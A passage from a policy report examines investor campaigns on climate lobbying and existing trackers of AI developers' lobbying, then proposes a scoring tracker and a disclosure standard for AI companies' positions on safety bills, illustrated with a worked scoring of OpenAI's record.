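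A proper test would compare companies that investors pressed with similar ones they left alone. This is difficult with Climate Action 100+ because it chose the largest emitters, and there are few similar companies to compare them with. Another approach would compare companies where a resolution narrowly passed with those where one narrowly failed, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike, but six majority votes are too few for that. Researchers would also need to measure lobbying from documents that companies don't write with investors in mind, such as the federal lobbying reports that Leippold and colleagues used.

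Climate Action 100+ cites research which found that companies under long-term pressure from several investors made faster progress on goals for cutting emissions. The result may not carry over to lobbying, because a company has more control over its own emissions targets than over an association with hundreds of members.

InfluenceMap also lacks independence. It helped develop the Standard, supplies investors with the evidence they use in meetings, grades the companies and reports on whether they have improved. Readers can check its individual scores against the sources it links to, but not its judgment that investor pressure "helped secure" the gains of 2024.

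### The retreat of American investors

In February 2024, JPMorgan's asset management arm, State Street Global Advisors and PIMCO left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its smaller international business. State Street and BlackRock objected to new requirements for members. House Republicans had also been investigating whether the initiative broke antitrust law. In January 2025, BlackRock left a separate alliance, Net Zero Asset Managers, which then suspended its activities.

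These firms vote on behalf of clients who own a large part of most big American companies. They can still support a resolution on lobbying without belonging to any alliance, but campaigners can no longer count on them to join the talks that come before it. The legal threat has affected the remaining members too. The initiative's latest update opens with a long notice that members must decide independently how to vote, and warns that even sharing information can create "the appearance of a potentially unlawful agreement".

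Progress stalled at about the same time. InfluenceMap's Ciara Ellis said in a statement from Climate Action 100+ (2025) that the quality of lobbying disclosures in North America had fallen by over 20% that year. In Canada, only 6 of the 40 companies tracked by a similar investor initiative improved the score for their own lobbying, according to CEC. The timing is consistent with companies relaxing once investors stop pressing, but the Trump administration's hostility to climate policy gave American companies another reason to say less about the subject. Climate Action 100+ noted in its 2025 results that US and Canadian companies mentioned climate change less often in their disclosures.

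The decline shows that voluntary disclosure can be reversed quickly. InfluenceMap has concluded that voluntary action is not enough and wants regulators to require companies to report on their climate lobbying. *Company lobbying and climate change* (Sullivan, Black and colleagues, 2022) had already suggested that governments consider ways to make this lobbying transparent. A legal duty would cover companies whose shareholders don't care about lobbying, though the poor accuracy of existing reports suggests that someone would still have to check the required ones.

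Climate Action 100+ has continued without the American firms. In April 2026 it published a simpler version of its benchmark, which it said was no less ambitious (Climate Action 100+ (2026)). The new assessments cover lobbying evidence up to July 31, 2026. They still grade a company's lobbying, the accuracy of its reporting and the quality of its review separately, so investors can see when a company has improved its reporting or review but not its lobbying.

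## Designing a tracker for AI developers' lobbying

InfluenceMap kept its own record of companies' lobbying, so it could show that most companies' lobbying reviews were incomplete. Nobody keeps a record that thorough for frontier AI developers, though several groups have started one.

### What the existing trackers record

AI Lab Watch was a website where Zach Stein-Perlman scored AI companies on safety. He also kept a page on company advocacy that covered the main state bills, preemption, the EU AI Act and super PACs, and linked to original documents. This was the tracker that listed OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53. The advocacy page had no scores, and Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, before the Illinois bills and the midterms.

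*Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI, pairs what AI executives say with what their companies do. One entry sets Dario Amodei's warning of large-scale destruction within one to three years beside Anthropic's lobbying "against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California". The quoted phrase fairly describes Anthropic's request in July 2024 to limit what the state could do before a catastrophe. But the entry doesn't mention that Anthropic told the governor a month later that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

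The most regular assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. The institute used a blunter name for it a year earlier, in *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025).

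Staff at the institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert gave each company a single letter grade per area and decided how much each indicator counted toward it. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. To earn an A for information sharing, a company must publish detailed safety information and advocate "publicly and legislatively" for stronger standards. A company gets an F if it withholds safety information and its messaging "actively undermines safety regulation" or misleads the public.

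The table summarizes the evidence on policy for six of the companies.

| Company | Main entries on policy | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, opposed preemption in 2025, gave $20 million to Public First Action | B+ |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, had no public stance on SB 53, supported preemption, endorsed SB 315. Its president co-founded Leading the Future | B− |
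| Google DeepMind | Opposed SB 1047 and wanted federal leadership. Associations linked to Google opposed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | B− |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 and supported preemption. Its associations opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315 | D+ |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported SB 1047. No public stance on anything else | D |
| Mistral | Its chief executive called EU regulation far from ideal but workable | D− |

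OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same grade, although OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and an association that Google belongs to opposed it. The grade also covers nine other matters, such as whether a company publishes its models' intended behavior, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has answered the institute's survey. Lobbying has no separate grade, so a reader cannot tell how much a company's policy record raised or lowered its grade.

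The written findings are more useful here than the grades. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI "align public-policy positions with stated safety commitments", and gives Google DeepMind the same advice about its leaders' commitments. The reviewers contrasted the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's political conduct, which they found "largely uncooperative". For OpenAI, they pointed to SB 53, its reversal in Illinois and its connection to Leading the Future. As the Google example shows, any tracker has to settle whose words count. Hassabis runs the unit that builds the models, so it seems fair to hold Google to what he says unless Google publicly disagrees with him.

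### What they leave out

The index's evidence on lobbying is thin. It lists OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 but not its testimony for SB 3444 the month before. It records no public stance by OpenAI on SB 53, although the reviewers wrote in the same document that OpenAI had opposed the bill. It dates OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act to 2023 and connects it to GPT-4, but OpenAI sent its White Paper, which was about GPT-3, in 2022. The entry for Mistral omits Cédric O's public campaign against the Act's rules for foundation models. The reviewers evidently knew more than was on the sheet, at least about Illinois, but readers cannot trace the reviewers' sources.

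One easy improvement would be for the institute to add survey questions about which bills each company lobbied on, which side it took, and where it disagreed with its trade associations. Five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, which has sections on whistleblowing, external testing, internal use of models, and safety practices, but none on lobbying.

An index that comes out twice a year is also too slow for legislators. Illinois senators announced SB 315 on May 13, and the House passed it two weeks later. A legislator who wanted to check in those weeks whether a developer's public support matched its private requests could not wait for a July report. InfluenceMap updates its most important profiles every week, and an AI tracker would need to do the same while legislatures are in session.

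### Choosing a benchmark without a Paris Agreement

LobbyMap works because nearly every government has accepted a temperature goal, and the IPCC has reviewed more than 1,500 scenarios to see which would meet it. AI has no treaty that sets an acceptable level of risk, and no comparable research on which laws would achieve one. A tracker for AI lobbying therefore needs a different benchmark.

A company's own statements are the obvious standard for judging its lobbying, because critics complain about the gap between the two. The company also can't easily dismiss a standard that it wrote. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to companies' conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and scored 16 companies on public evidence. OpenAI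 scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

That ranking covers evidence up to the end of 2024, the year OpenAI opposed SB 1047. A company can keep most of its promises and still lobby against a law that would make them binding. Statements about regulation itself, such as Sam Altman's suggestion to the Senate that the government license powerful models, are the most relevant to a lobbying tracker. Statements about a company's own conduct are weaker evidence of what regulation it should support.

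Companies can also lower this benchmark by promising less. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. If a tracker used only a company's latest wording, each retreat could improve the company's score. The tracker should keep old statements on the page with their dates, and show each withdrawal as a separate event. A company may change its mind for good reasons, so its new position could become the benchmark after a fixed period, perhaps a year.

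One advantage of the 2024 Seoul commitments is that 16 companies accepted the same text. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, already rates companies on them, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. But the commitments concern the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. They don't cover liability or preemption, the subjects of some of the worst disputes, and they don't oblige a company to support any law.

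Enacted laws are more specific. A tracker could check whether a developer defends SB 53's reporting duties or tries to remove them. But legislators had weakened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act by the final versions, so a company that had pressed for the cuts would get the top score for supporting the result. InfluenceMap's exception for such cases depends on knowing who influenced which changes. It would be simpler to score each comment against the text legislators were considering when the company made it.

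Expert reports, such as the one Newsom commissioned after his veto, are independent of any one company's promises, but the people running a tracker would largely determine its results by choosing which report to use. It is hard to accuse InfluenceMap of choosing a friendly panel, because the IPCC has 195 member governments and a formal process for reviewing drafts and agreeing on findings. An AI tracker that relied on one governor's advisers would not have that defense.

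It is probably best to judge a company's consistency against its own statements, and to judge how demanding its preferred rules are against a published list of legal duties. The list can draw on bills, enacted laws and expert reports. Ranking the duties would still take judgment, and the tracker's publisher should acknowledge this instead of calling the tracker neutral.

### Consistency and strength need separate scores

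Each piece of lobbying would get two scores from −2 to +2. The consistency score compares it with what the company has said in public. The strength score measures how far the company supports binding safety rules:

| Strength score | What the company does |
|---|---|
| +2 | Supports a bill with binding duties and outside checks, such as audits or licenses, or asks for a stricter bill |
| +1 | Supports a bill that mainly requires disclosure |
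| 0 | Takes an unclear position, or supports a bill with no safety duties |
| −1 | Asks for changes or exemptions that would weaken a bill |
| −2 | Opposes a bill outright, or supports one that removes existing protections |

Four imaginary companies show why a tracker should not merge the two scores.

| Company | What it says | What it lobbies for | Consistency | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
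| A | AI safety laws are premature | The defeat of every safety bill | +2 | −2 |
| B | Powerful models should need a license | The defeat of every safety bill | −2 | −2 |
| C | Powerful models should need a license | A licensing bill | +2 | +2 |
| D | AI safety laws are premature | An audit bill, in private | −2 | +2 |

Company A openly opposes regulation. Its average would be zero, the same as Company D's, although the two want opposite things. Nobody could tell from that zero whether either company was honest or which laws it wanted.

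Mistral is the closest real example of Company A. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", and its adviser publicly fought the EU's rules. Mistral would score well on consistency, even though the Future of Life Institute ranks it last overall. Its strength score would be low, but having signed the Code of Practice would probably keep it above −2.

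Company A gets good marks even though it fights every safety law. Legislators who meet it know what it wants and can discount its advice, whereas Company B may persuade them that it is an ally. The strength score still shows what would happen to the law if either company succeeded in its lobbying.

A high strength score also doesn't prove good judgment, since even a call for costly audits of every small model would earn +2. Readers who think such rules do more harm than good can treat lower strength scores as better, which they could not do with a combined grade.

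### An illustration with OpenAI's record

The scores below illustrate the arithmetic and are not a finished assessment of OpenAI. They apply the strength scale to four episodes in which the company took a position on a state bill. The weights depend only on the year, with 1 for 2024, 2 for 2025 and 3 for 2026.

| Episode | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to SB 1047 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
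| Letter to Newsom during the debate on SB 53 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Testimony for SB 3444 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| Endorsement of SB 315 | +2 | 3 | +6 |
| Total | | 9 | −4 |

The weighted average is −4 ÷ 9, or −0.44, which suggests that OpenAI has leaned against binding rules. A consistency score would need a separate judgment for each row. SB 3444 would be the hardest to judge, because asking for protection from lawsuits doesn't directly contradict a call for testing or licensing.

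Several choices in this example are open to dispute, and each changes the result.

| Change to the original four episodes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the SB 53 letter because it is ambiguous | −2 ÷ 7 | −0.29 |
| Add Leading the Future at −2 with a weight of 3 | −10 ÷ 12 | −0.83 |
| Add Leading the Future at −2 with half that weight | −7 ÷ 10.5 | −0.67 |
| Score SB 3444 as 0, accepting OpenAI's account that it did not support the liability shield | +2 ÷ 9 | +0.22 |
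| Add OpenAI's request in August 2026 for a stricter SB 53, at +2 with a weight of 3 | +2 ÷ 12 | +0.17 |

Scoring SB 3444 as 0 is too generous, because the shield was the center of the bill. Adding Leading the Future at full weight is too harsh, because there is no good evidence that OpenAI funded or directed the group. The August request clearly belongs in a current record, and including it raises the average from below zero to above zero.

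Under LobbyMap's formula and grade bands, −0.44 would be an E+, −0.29 a D− and −0.83 an E−. A newspaper would probably print the letter grade. But these three grades differ only because of disagreement over whether to count one ambiguous letter and whether to treat a company president's personal donations as the company's.

A tracker should publish the scored episodes before any average. It should also fix its rules on ambiguous letters, associations and executives' gifts before it scores anyone. Otherwise, a company could reasonably suspect that analysts chose the rule that hurt it. If the tracker does publish an average, it should show the range of averages that defensible scoring choices produce, and it should not rank two companies whose ranges overlap. For OpenAI, a plain sentence would serve readers better than a number: "OpenAI mostly opposed or tried to weaken state safety bills until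 May 2026, and has supported stricter ones since."

More evidence would make the average steadier. With a total weight of 9, changing one 2026 episode from −2 to +2 raises the average by 1.33 points, but with 100 equally weighted items it would raise it by only 0.04. Even a steady average would hide the order of events. A legislator deciding whether to trust OpenAI's support for a bill in 2027 would learn more from the dated sequence of −2, −1, −2 and +2 than from the average of −0.44.

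### Would two scorers agree?

Stanford's transparency indexes are a useful precedent, although they measure what developers disclose about their models, not their lobbying. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers separately answered 100 yes-or-no questions about each of ten companies and agreed 85.2% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67. This implies that they would have agreed on about 55% of the answers by chance alone.

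Wang and colleagues agreed on only 75.6% of their scores, and they attributed much of the disagreement to vague commitments. Scorers for a lobbying tracker would probably agree less often at first, because the tracker has five possible scores and the statements can be just as vague. The tracker should publish a weighted kappa, which treats a dispute between −2 and −1 as less serious than one between −2 and +2. If scorers often disagree about one kind of evidence, such as letters that don't name a bill, the written rules need revising.

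AI could help with the search for evidence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used an AI agent alongside human searchers for six companies. Of the 100 indicators for each company, the agent found additional information on an average of 13 and missed information that people had found on an average of 8. But the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was one of the six companies. A lobbying tracker could use models from several developers to find documents and leave the scoring to people.

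### Replies and funding

Companies should see their entries before publication. The Stanford researchers gave companies two weeks to contest their scores in 2023. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they exchanged emails and held video meetings with companies over several weeks, and some companies disclosed new information as a result. A lobbying tracker could prompt similar disclosures. For example, if OpenAI objected to its score for the SB 53 letter, it could publish the amendments it had asked for in private.

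Two weeks is too long to wait for a reply when a vote is days away, so urgent entries might need a 48-hour deadline, with late replies added when they arrive. The tracker should print replies beside the scores and correct factual errors, but it should not raise a score because of a private assurance. Some objections will concern the method. Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalizes companies that release their models openly, and readers would benefit from seeing that argument next to the grade.

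Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. The Future of Life Institute says it chose panelists without such conflicts, but one of them is Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group. Her judgment of OpenAI may be fair, but outsiders cannot check because the institute does not reveal individual grades or who graded which area. If all seven panelists graded an area, one who was a full letter too harsh would lower the average by about 0.14 points. With only three graders, the average would fall by 0.33 points, enough to turn a B− into a C+.

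The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could sincerely oppose that prohibition and lobby against it without being inconsistent. People who disagree with the institute would find it easier to trust the consistency score if it left out such tests.

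A tracker should refuse money from developers, their executives and the super PAC networks. Donors who own shares in a developer are a less obvious problem, because someone with a large stake in Anthropic might sincerely want better scrutiny of lobbying but would also profit if the tracker embarrassed OpenAI. The tracker should publish its donors and their relevant holdings, and scorers should declare their own shares and past employers.

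The tracker could run with a small staff. InfluenceMap has 75 staff in seven countries, according to its *Impact Report* (2025), but it covers more than 1,300 companies and associations. It assesses over 30,000 items a year, according to its *LobbyMap Methodology*, or about 23 for each organization. At that rate, nine developers and fifteen associations would produce roughly 550 items. Even if the true number were 2,000 and two people each spent an hour on every item, scoring would take about 4,000 hours, or two full-time jobs. Records requests and state legislatures would add to that work, but a handful of people could still handle it. Relying on one person would be risky, as AI Lab Watch shows.

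### How companies could game the scores

The easiest way for a company to raise its score is to endorse bills that would require little of it. In 2024 OpenAI named three federal bills it supported, none of which required a developer to test a model. If each had earned +1, OpenAI's average would have been +0.25 despite its −2 for SB 1047. On the strength scale above, the three bills earn 0 because they contain no safety duties. The tracker could also leave such bills out of the average, so that a company could not use them to dilute its opposition.

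A tracker can also give too much credit for late endorsements. A company can wait until a bill is certain to pass and then endorse it, as Build American AI did with SB 315. An endorsement after the final vote should carry little weight, though it may still help persuade a governor to sign. A company can also ask for cuts to a bill in private and then endorse what is left. The tracker could score the requests and the endorsement separately, but only if the requests become public.

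Companies can also let their trade associations oppose bills for them. The tracker should list an association's letter under every developer that belongs to the association, weighted by the developer's role in it. It should not penalize a developer that publicly dissents. The Future of Life Institute lists the same association's opposition to SB 315 under both Google and Meta, which is an improvement on its treatment of SB 53.

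### Companies that respond by saying less

LobbyMap does not lower a company's score for missing evidence. That is fair to a company with no interest in a policy, but it rewards one that lobbies quietly. A developer that openly opposes a bill gets −2, while one that says nothing and lets an association lobby against it loses much less. A developer can also protect its consistency score by no longer making specific statements about safety, which would leave the public worse informed.

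Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* examined 466 companies and associations that had attended recent UN climate summits and found that the vast majority were silent or non-committal on climate policy. Many may have had little to say, so this doesn't show that scoring made them quiet.

The evidence from AI is mixed. The number of companies that submitted reports to the Stanford researchers fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. Fear of a bad score is only one possible reason, because the researchers had also replaced or changed most of their questions and made several stricter, and one company said its team was too busy. Participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey has risen, according to the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who told Axios that companies had at first shown little or no interest. But xAI, which had answered before, did not respond in 2026.

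A tracker can discourage silence without treating it as opposition. The Stanford researchers scored six companies that had not submitted reports, including Anthropic and xAI, so a company could not stay out of the index by refusing to take part. PRI, a network of responsible investors, goes further in its guidance, which treats a company's failure to disclose which associations it belongs to or what it pays them as a warning sign in itself.

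For AI, the tracker could publish a coverage figure beside the two scores. If the tracker follows ten major bills and a developer has taken a public position on three, the developer's coverage is 30%. Scoring each of the other seven as −2 would be unfair and would encourage companies to issue empty statements about bills they had not studied.

Some federal lobbying reports list bills by number, so when a developer reports lobbying on a bill but has stated no position, the tracker could mark the bill "lobbied, position undisclosed". The label does not imply wrongdoing, and the company can have it removed at any time by publishing what it asked for.

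## Designing a disclosure standard for AI developers' lobbying

A tracker can mark a bill "lobbied, position undisclosed", but only the company can supply the position. Large technology companies already publish a good deal about their political spending. They publish much less about what they ask legislators to change, which matters more for judging whether their lobbying matches their stated safety positions.

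### What companies publish now

The table draws on Google's *Transparency*, the political engagement page of Meta and the August 2025 policy of Microsoft.

| | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | Yearly list of the groups that get its largest payments | "Representative" list | Yearly list |
| Dues | Not listed | Not listed | A range for each association, and how much of the money went to lobbying or politics |
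| Company's political gifts | Updated every quarter | Updated twice a year | Updated twice a year, including gifts to 501(c)(4) groups |
| Board oversight | A committee reviews lobbying every year | A committee oversees the policy on political gifts | A committee receives reports twice a year |

Microsoft's figures on dues are the most useful. Its *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships* lists a payment of between $500,000 and $999,999 to the US Chamber of Commerce in fiscal year 2024, of which $283,500 went to lobbying or political expenses that Microsoft could not deduct from its taxes. That is between 28% and 57% of the payment, and only an exact figure for the dues would narrow the range.

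Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists hundreds of groups for 2025, including TechNet and CCIA as well as the Alvin Ailey Dance Foundation. It gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell an important lobbying ally from a minor sponsorship. Meta's list includes the AI Alliance, whose letter against the RAISE Act named no members. Google and Meta both say they don't endorse everything the groups they list do, which leaves unclear whether either company agreed with CCIA's request to veto the RAISE Act. Oil companies gave climate investors the same answer about their own trade groups.

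OpenAI and Anthropic are more open about particular bills. In its June 3 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as common frameworks for the states. It said it would support preempting state laws on the same risks "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". It also backed four California bills at once, including one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* has separate sections on lobbying, memberships and political groups. Anthropic has published its endorsements and announced its large gifts one at a time.

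OpenAI told CNN that it was not funding PACs or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*.

### OpenAI's letter on SB 1119

OpenAI's letter of August 28, 2026 on SB 1119, a California bill on children's use of companion chatbots, is a good example of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI (2026) told Governor Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill and listed seven provisions it backed, including age checks, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. Anyone can now compare OpenAI's later lobbying with that list, and a request to drop the audits would clearly contradict it.

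But the letter leaves out what OpenAI asked for while legislators were writing the bill. A California governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it, so letters to the governor usually come after the bargaining. OpenAI praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" (ChatGPT's ability to draw on earlier conversations) but didn't say whether it had requested this. It also wrote that there would be opportunities to "improve key provisions" later, but didn't say which provisions. An outsider can't tell from the letter whether OpenAI strengthened the bill, weakened it or simply liked it as it was.

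### A model standard

The Global Standard that climate investors promote relies mainly on yearly reports. AI bills can pass within weeks, so most of the deadlines below are in days. The standard proposed here would apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold in SB 53. It would cover bills, regulations and official codes on AI safety, liability for harm from AI, and preemption.

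| Clause | What the company publishes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Whether it supports or opposes each bill it lobbies on, and what would change its mind | Five days after it first lobbies on the bill, and after each change |
| Letters and testimony | The full text | Five days |
| Proposed amendments | The wording, or a summary if it made the request in conversation | 14 days, or before the final vote or signature if that comes first |
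| Spending | Totals for each country and US state, including executives' time, outside firms and advertising | 20 days after each quarter |
| Associations | Exact dues, any leadership role, and a review of disagreements | Yearly, but five days for a disagreement over a named bill |
| Company gifts | Recipients, amounts, unpaid pledges and any conditions on the money | Five days |
| Executives' gifts | Gifts above $100,000 per election cycle to groups that work mainly on AI policy, and any cancelled pledges | Five days after the company learns of them |
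| Board responsibility | The name of the director who signs the register and the yearly review | Yearly, and after each change |
| Departures | A written reason for lobbying against a stated safety position | With the position, or within 14 days of an outsider's question |

### Testing the clauses on past disputes

The clause on positions would have helped most in Illinois. OpenAI testified for SB 3444 on April 9, 2026, so it would have had to record its position on the liability shield by April 14. Its statement that it did not support the shield became public on May 15. Lehane's letter of August 11, 2025 did not mention SB 53, so the clause would have worked in California only if the register counted a request for an exemption from a bill's duties as lobbying on that bill. OpenAI's position would then have been public by August 16, almost three weeks before the last major amendments. In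 New York, Google and Meta would have had to say which side their lobbyists took on the RAISE Act.

A requirement to publish proposed amendments would have made the biggest difference in the EU. A 14-day deadline would have made OpenAI's White Paper public by mid-October 2022 instead of June 2023, so senators could have asked Altman about it when he testified in May 2023. In the SB 1047 dispute, the requirement would have added less because OpenAI's and Anthropic's letters were already public, but it would still have covered any changes that OpenAI requested privately during its months of talks with Wiener's staff.

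The same clause would have required Anthropic to publish its draft federal bill within two weeks of giving it to congressional offices. A two-week deadline would have been too late for SB 315, so the standard also requires publication before the final vote. Voters might then have learned who asked to delay the main duties until 2028.

Spending totals would have revealed the least in all these cases because they don't show what a company wanted, but they are still worth having if they are complete. Campaign for Accountability's *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* (2025) accuses Google of using a legal method that leaves its executives' lobbying out of its federal reports. Counting executives' time would close that gap.

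TechNet, whose members include Google, spoke against the audits in SB 315 on May 20. Under a five-day deadline for responding to an association's position, Google would have had to state any disagreement by May 25, two days before the House vote. A ten-day deadline would have let it wait until three days after the vote. In New York, the five-day deadline would have required Google and Meta to say in June 2025 whether they, like CCIA, wanted a veto, six months before Hochul signed the bill.

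A yearly review would come too late for those votes but could show a pattern in a company's lobbying. The standard would need to fix which trade associations the review covers, because companies can otherwise leave out the awkward ones. InfluenceMap found that Microsoft's January 2024 climate review covered only US associations, so it omitted BusinessEurope. The review also did not mention that a Microsoft executive sat on the US Chamber of Commerce's board.

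Companies should publish the conditions on their gifts as well as the amounts, as Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action shows. Anthropic revealed that the group could not spend the money on elections only after a reporter asked whether the gift broke a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the delay let an impression of "electoral firepower" persist. It also describes an ad in which Public First Action praised a New Jersey congressman, Josh Gottheimer, and told voters to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Readers could judge whether the gift's terms allowed such an ad if those terms were public.

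Meta updates its own list of donations only twice a year, so a January donation to one of its four political groups might not appear there until after the spring primaries. State filings may show it sooner.

The rule on executives' gifts would have covered Brockman's change of plan. A five-day deadline would have made his June 11 message to staff public by June 16, a week before Bores's primary, instead of September 30. California protects employees' political activity, so a company should ask executives for this information rather than demand it, and record a refusal as "declined to say". The threshold keeps small gifts from obscuring the important ones. Transformer's *Anthropic* lists 384 contributions to Anthropic's employee-funded PAC alone.

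Naming a director would have made someone responsible for checking, though it would not have revealed anything by itself. Amodei said he had not read the bill that Anthropic gave to Congress. A director who had to sign the register would have had a reason to ask who had read it. At OpenAI, staff worried about Leading the Future took their complaints to Lehane, who had advised on its founding. A board member could have heard them more impartially.

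Companies will often deny that they have departed from a stated position, so outsiders need a way to ask them to explain apparent departures. In October 2023, for example, outsiders could have asked Google about its request to reject the EU's tier for the most capable models. If Google had replied that the extinction statement did not endorse any particular rule, readers would have learned how little the statement committed it to.

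### Objections to the standard

Private talks can improve a bill. Before SB 315, legislators negotiated privately with OpenAI, which eventually accepted audits. It might have been less flexible if every tentative offer had appeared online the next day. Sponsors also benefit from candid technical advice, which is presumably one reason Bores sent early drafts of the RAISE Act to AI companies. The 14-day delay allows time for both, and the company does not have to publish a legislator's side of the conversation.

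The delay doesn't fully answer the objection, because negotiators who expect publication may still be more guarded, and some would switch to vague hints that they don't have to record. But legislators vote on the public's behalf, so they should know before voting which clauses a company asked for. When a bill passes within days, I expect that benefit to outweigh the loss of some privacy, though these cases can't prove it.

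The paperwork would add little to the lobbying work of companies this size. If a developer lobbied on 60 relevant bills a year, recording them at five hours each would take 300 hours. Retaliation is a more serious concern. *2026 Proxy Season* (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2026) warns companies of "an executive eager to punish perceived enemies". A developer that openly opposed the White House on preemption might fear losing its government contracts, while a rival that disclosed nothing would be safer. This is a good argument for applying the same rules to every large developer.

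The First Amendment limits what federal and state governments can force companies to publish, but companies can still adopt the standard voluntarily. Courts have generally accepted disclosure laws for lobbying and election money. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to report their funding, after interpreting it to cover only direct contact with Congress about legislation. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules. Colorado already requires lobbyists to report their positions on bills. A legal duty to disclose positions and political gifts would have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

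Requiring developers to disclose payments to nonprofits is harder. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report the names of their major donors to the state, because it was not narrowly tailored to the state's needs. A law that covered every payment to every group could fail for the same reason, so a law limited to payments for lobbying on AI bills would be safer.

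The clause on departures is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it would make a company explain its opinions on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a social media company against a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Legislators could avoid a similar lawsuit by making this clause voluntary.

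### What shareholders can do

Shareholders of listed developers can propose such a standard, but at Alphabet and Meta the founders can outvote everyone else. Two proposals for a yearly lobbying report at Alphabet won 17.85% (PRI, *Lobbying report at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*) and 18.98% (PRI, *Report on Lobbying Activities at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*) of the vote. Proposals on climate lobbying won 19.04% (PRI, *Climate lobbying proposal at Alphabet*) and 14.19% (PRI, *Paris-Aligned Climate Lobbying*).

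These results understate outside support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports that shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes, of which up to 8.36 billion came from special shares that carry ten votes each. Insiders hold almost all of those shares. If all 8.36 billion votes went against a proposal that got 18.98%, its 2.35 billion votes would be about 59% of the remaining 4.01 billion. The same calculation gives 55% and 59% for two of the other proposals and 44% for the weakest. These estimates are rough because the votes took place in different years, when the number of shares differed. At Chevron, which has no controlling founder, a climate lobbying proposal passed with 53% in 2020, Ramani reports in *Blueprint for Responsible Policy Engagement on Climate Change*.

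None of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet in 2026 concerned lobbying, and Barchart (2026) mentions no lobbying proposals among Meta's ten. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission has stopped reviewing companies' decisions to exclude proposals, and none of the seven proposals that Amazon tried to exclude reached a vote.

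Investors would also need a better shareholder proposal. In the one ICCR (2024) lists for Alphabet, investors ask the company to disclose its lobbying policies, its payments and how it decides on them, but not which side it took on any bill. The climate proposals are a closer model because they cover conflicts between a company's lobbying and a public goal.

Agreements with companies may achieve more than shareholder votes. In 2026, the Center for Political Accountability's partners asked 29 companies to disclose their election spending and have their boards oversee it. Carroll and colleagues report that 10 companies agreed to at least part of this, while the 12 proposals that went to a vote averaged 31.7% support.

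The center also helps produce the CPA-Zicklin Index, which scores about 1,000 large listed US companies on their policies for disclosing and overseeing political spending. *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index Finds Strong Corporate Support for Robust Political Disclosure and Accountability* (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2025) counts 112 companies in the S&P 500 that scored at least 90%, up from 28 in 2015. Tesla and Palantir scored zero. The index shows that voluntary disclosure can spread widely, but it does not measure what the money was for, so a developer could score 100% while openly funding campaigns against every AI safety bill.

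### Stock listings and legislation

OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the index because they are not yet listed. Campaign Legal Center reported in September that both were worth close to $1 trillion and moving toward a listing. Once they are public, shareholders can file lobbying proposals, though new investors would normally have to hold shares for at least a year first. Special voting shares could also make those proposals as hard to pass as they are at Alphabet. Large investors therefore have more leverage before the listing, when the companies want their money and could adopt the standard as part of the offer. A listed company that misleads investors about something important can also face lawsuits, which would give it a reason to keep the register accurate.

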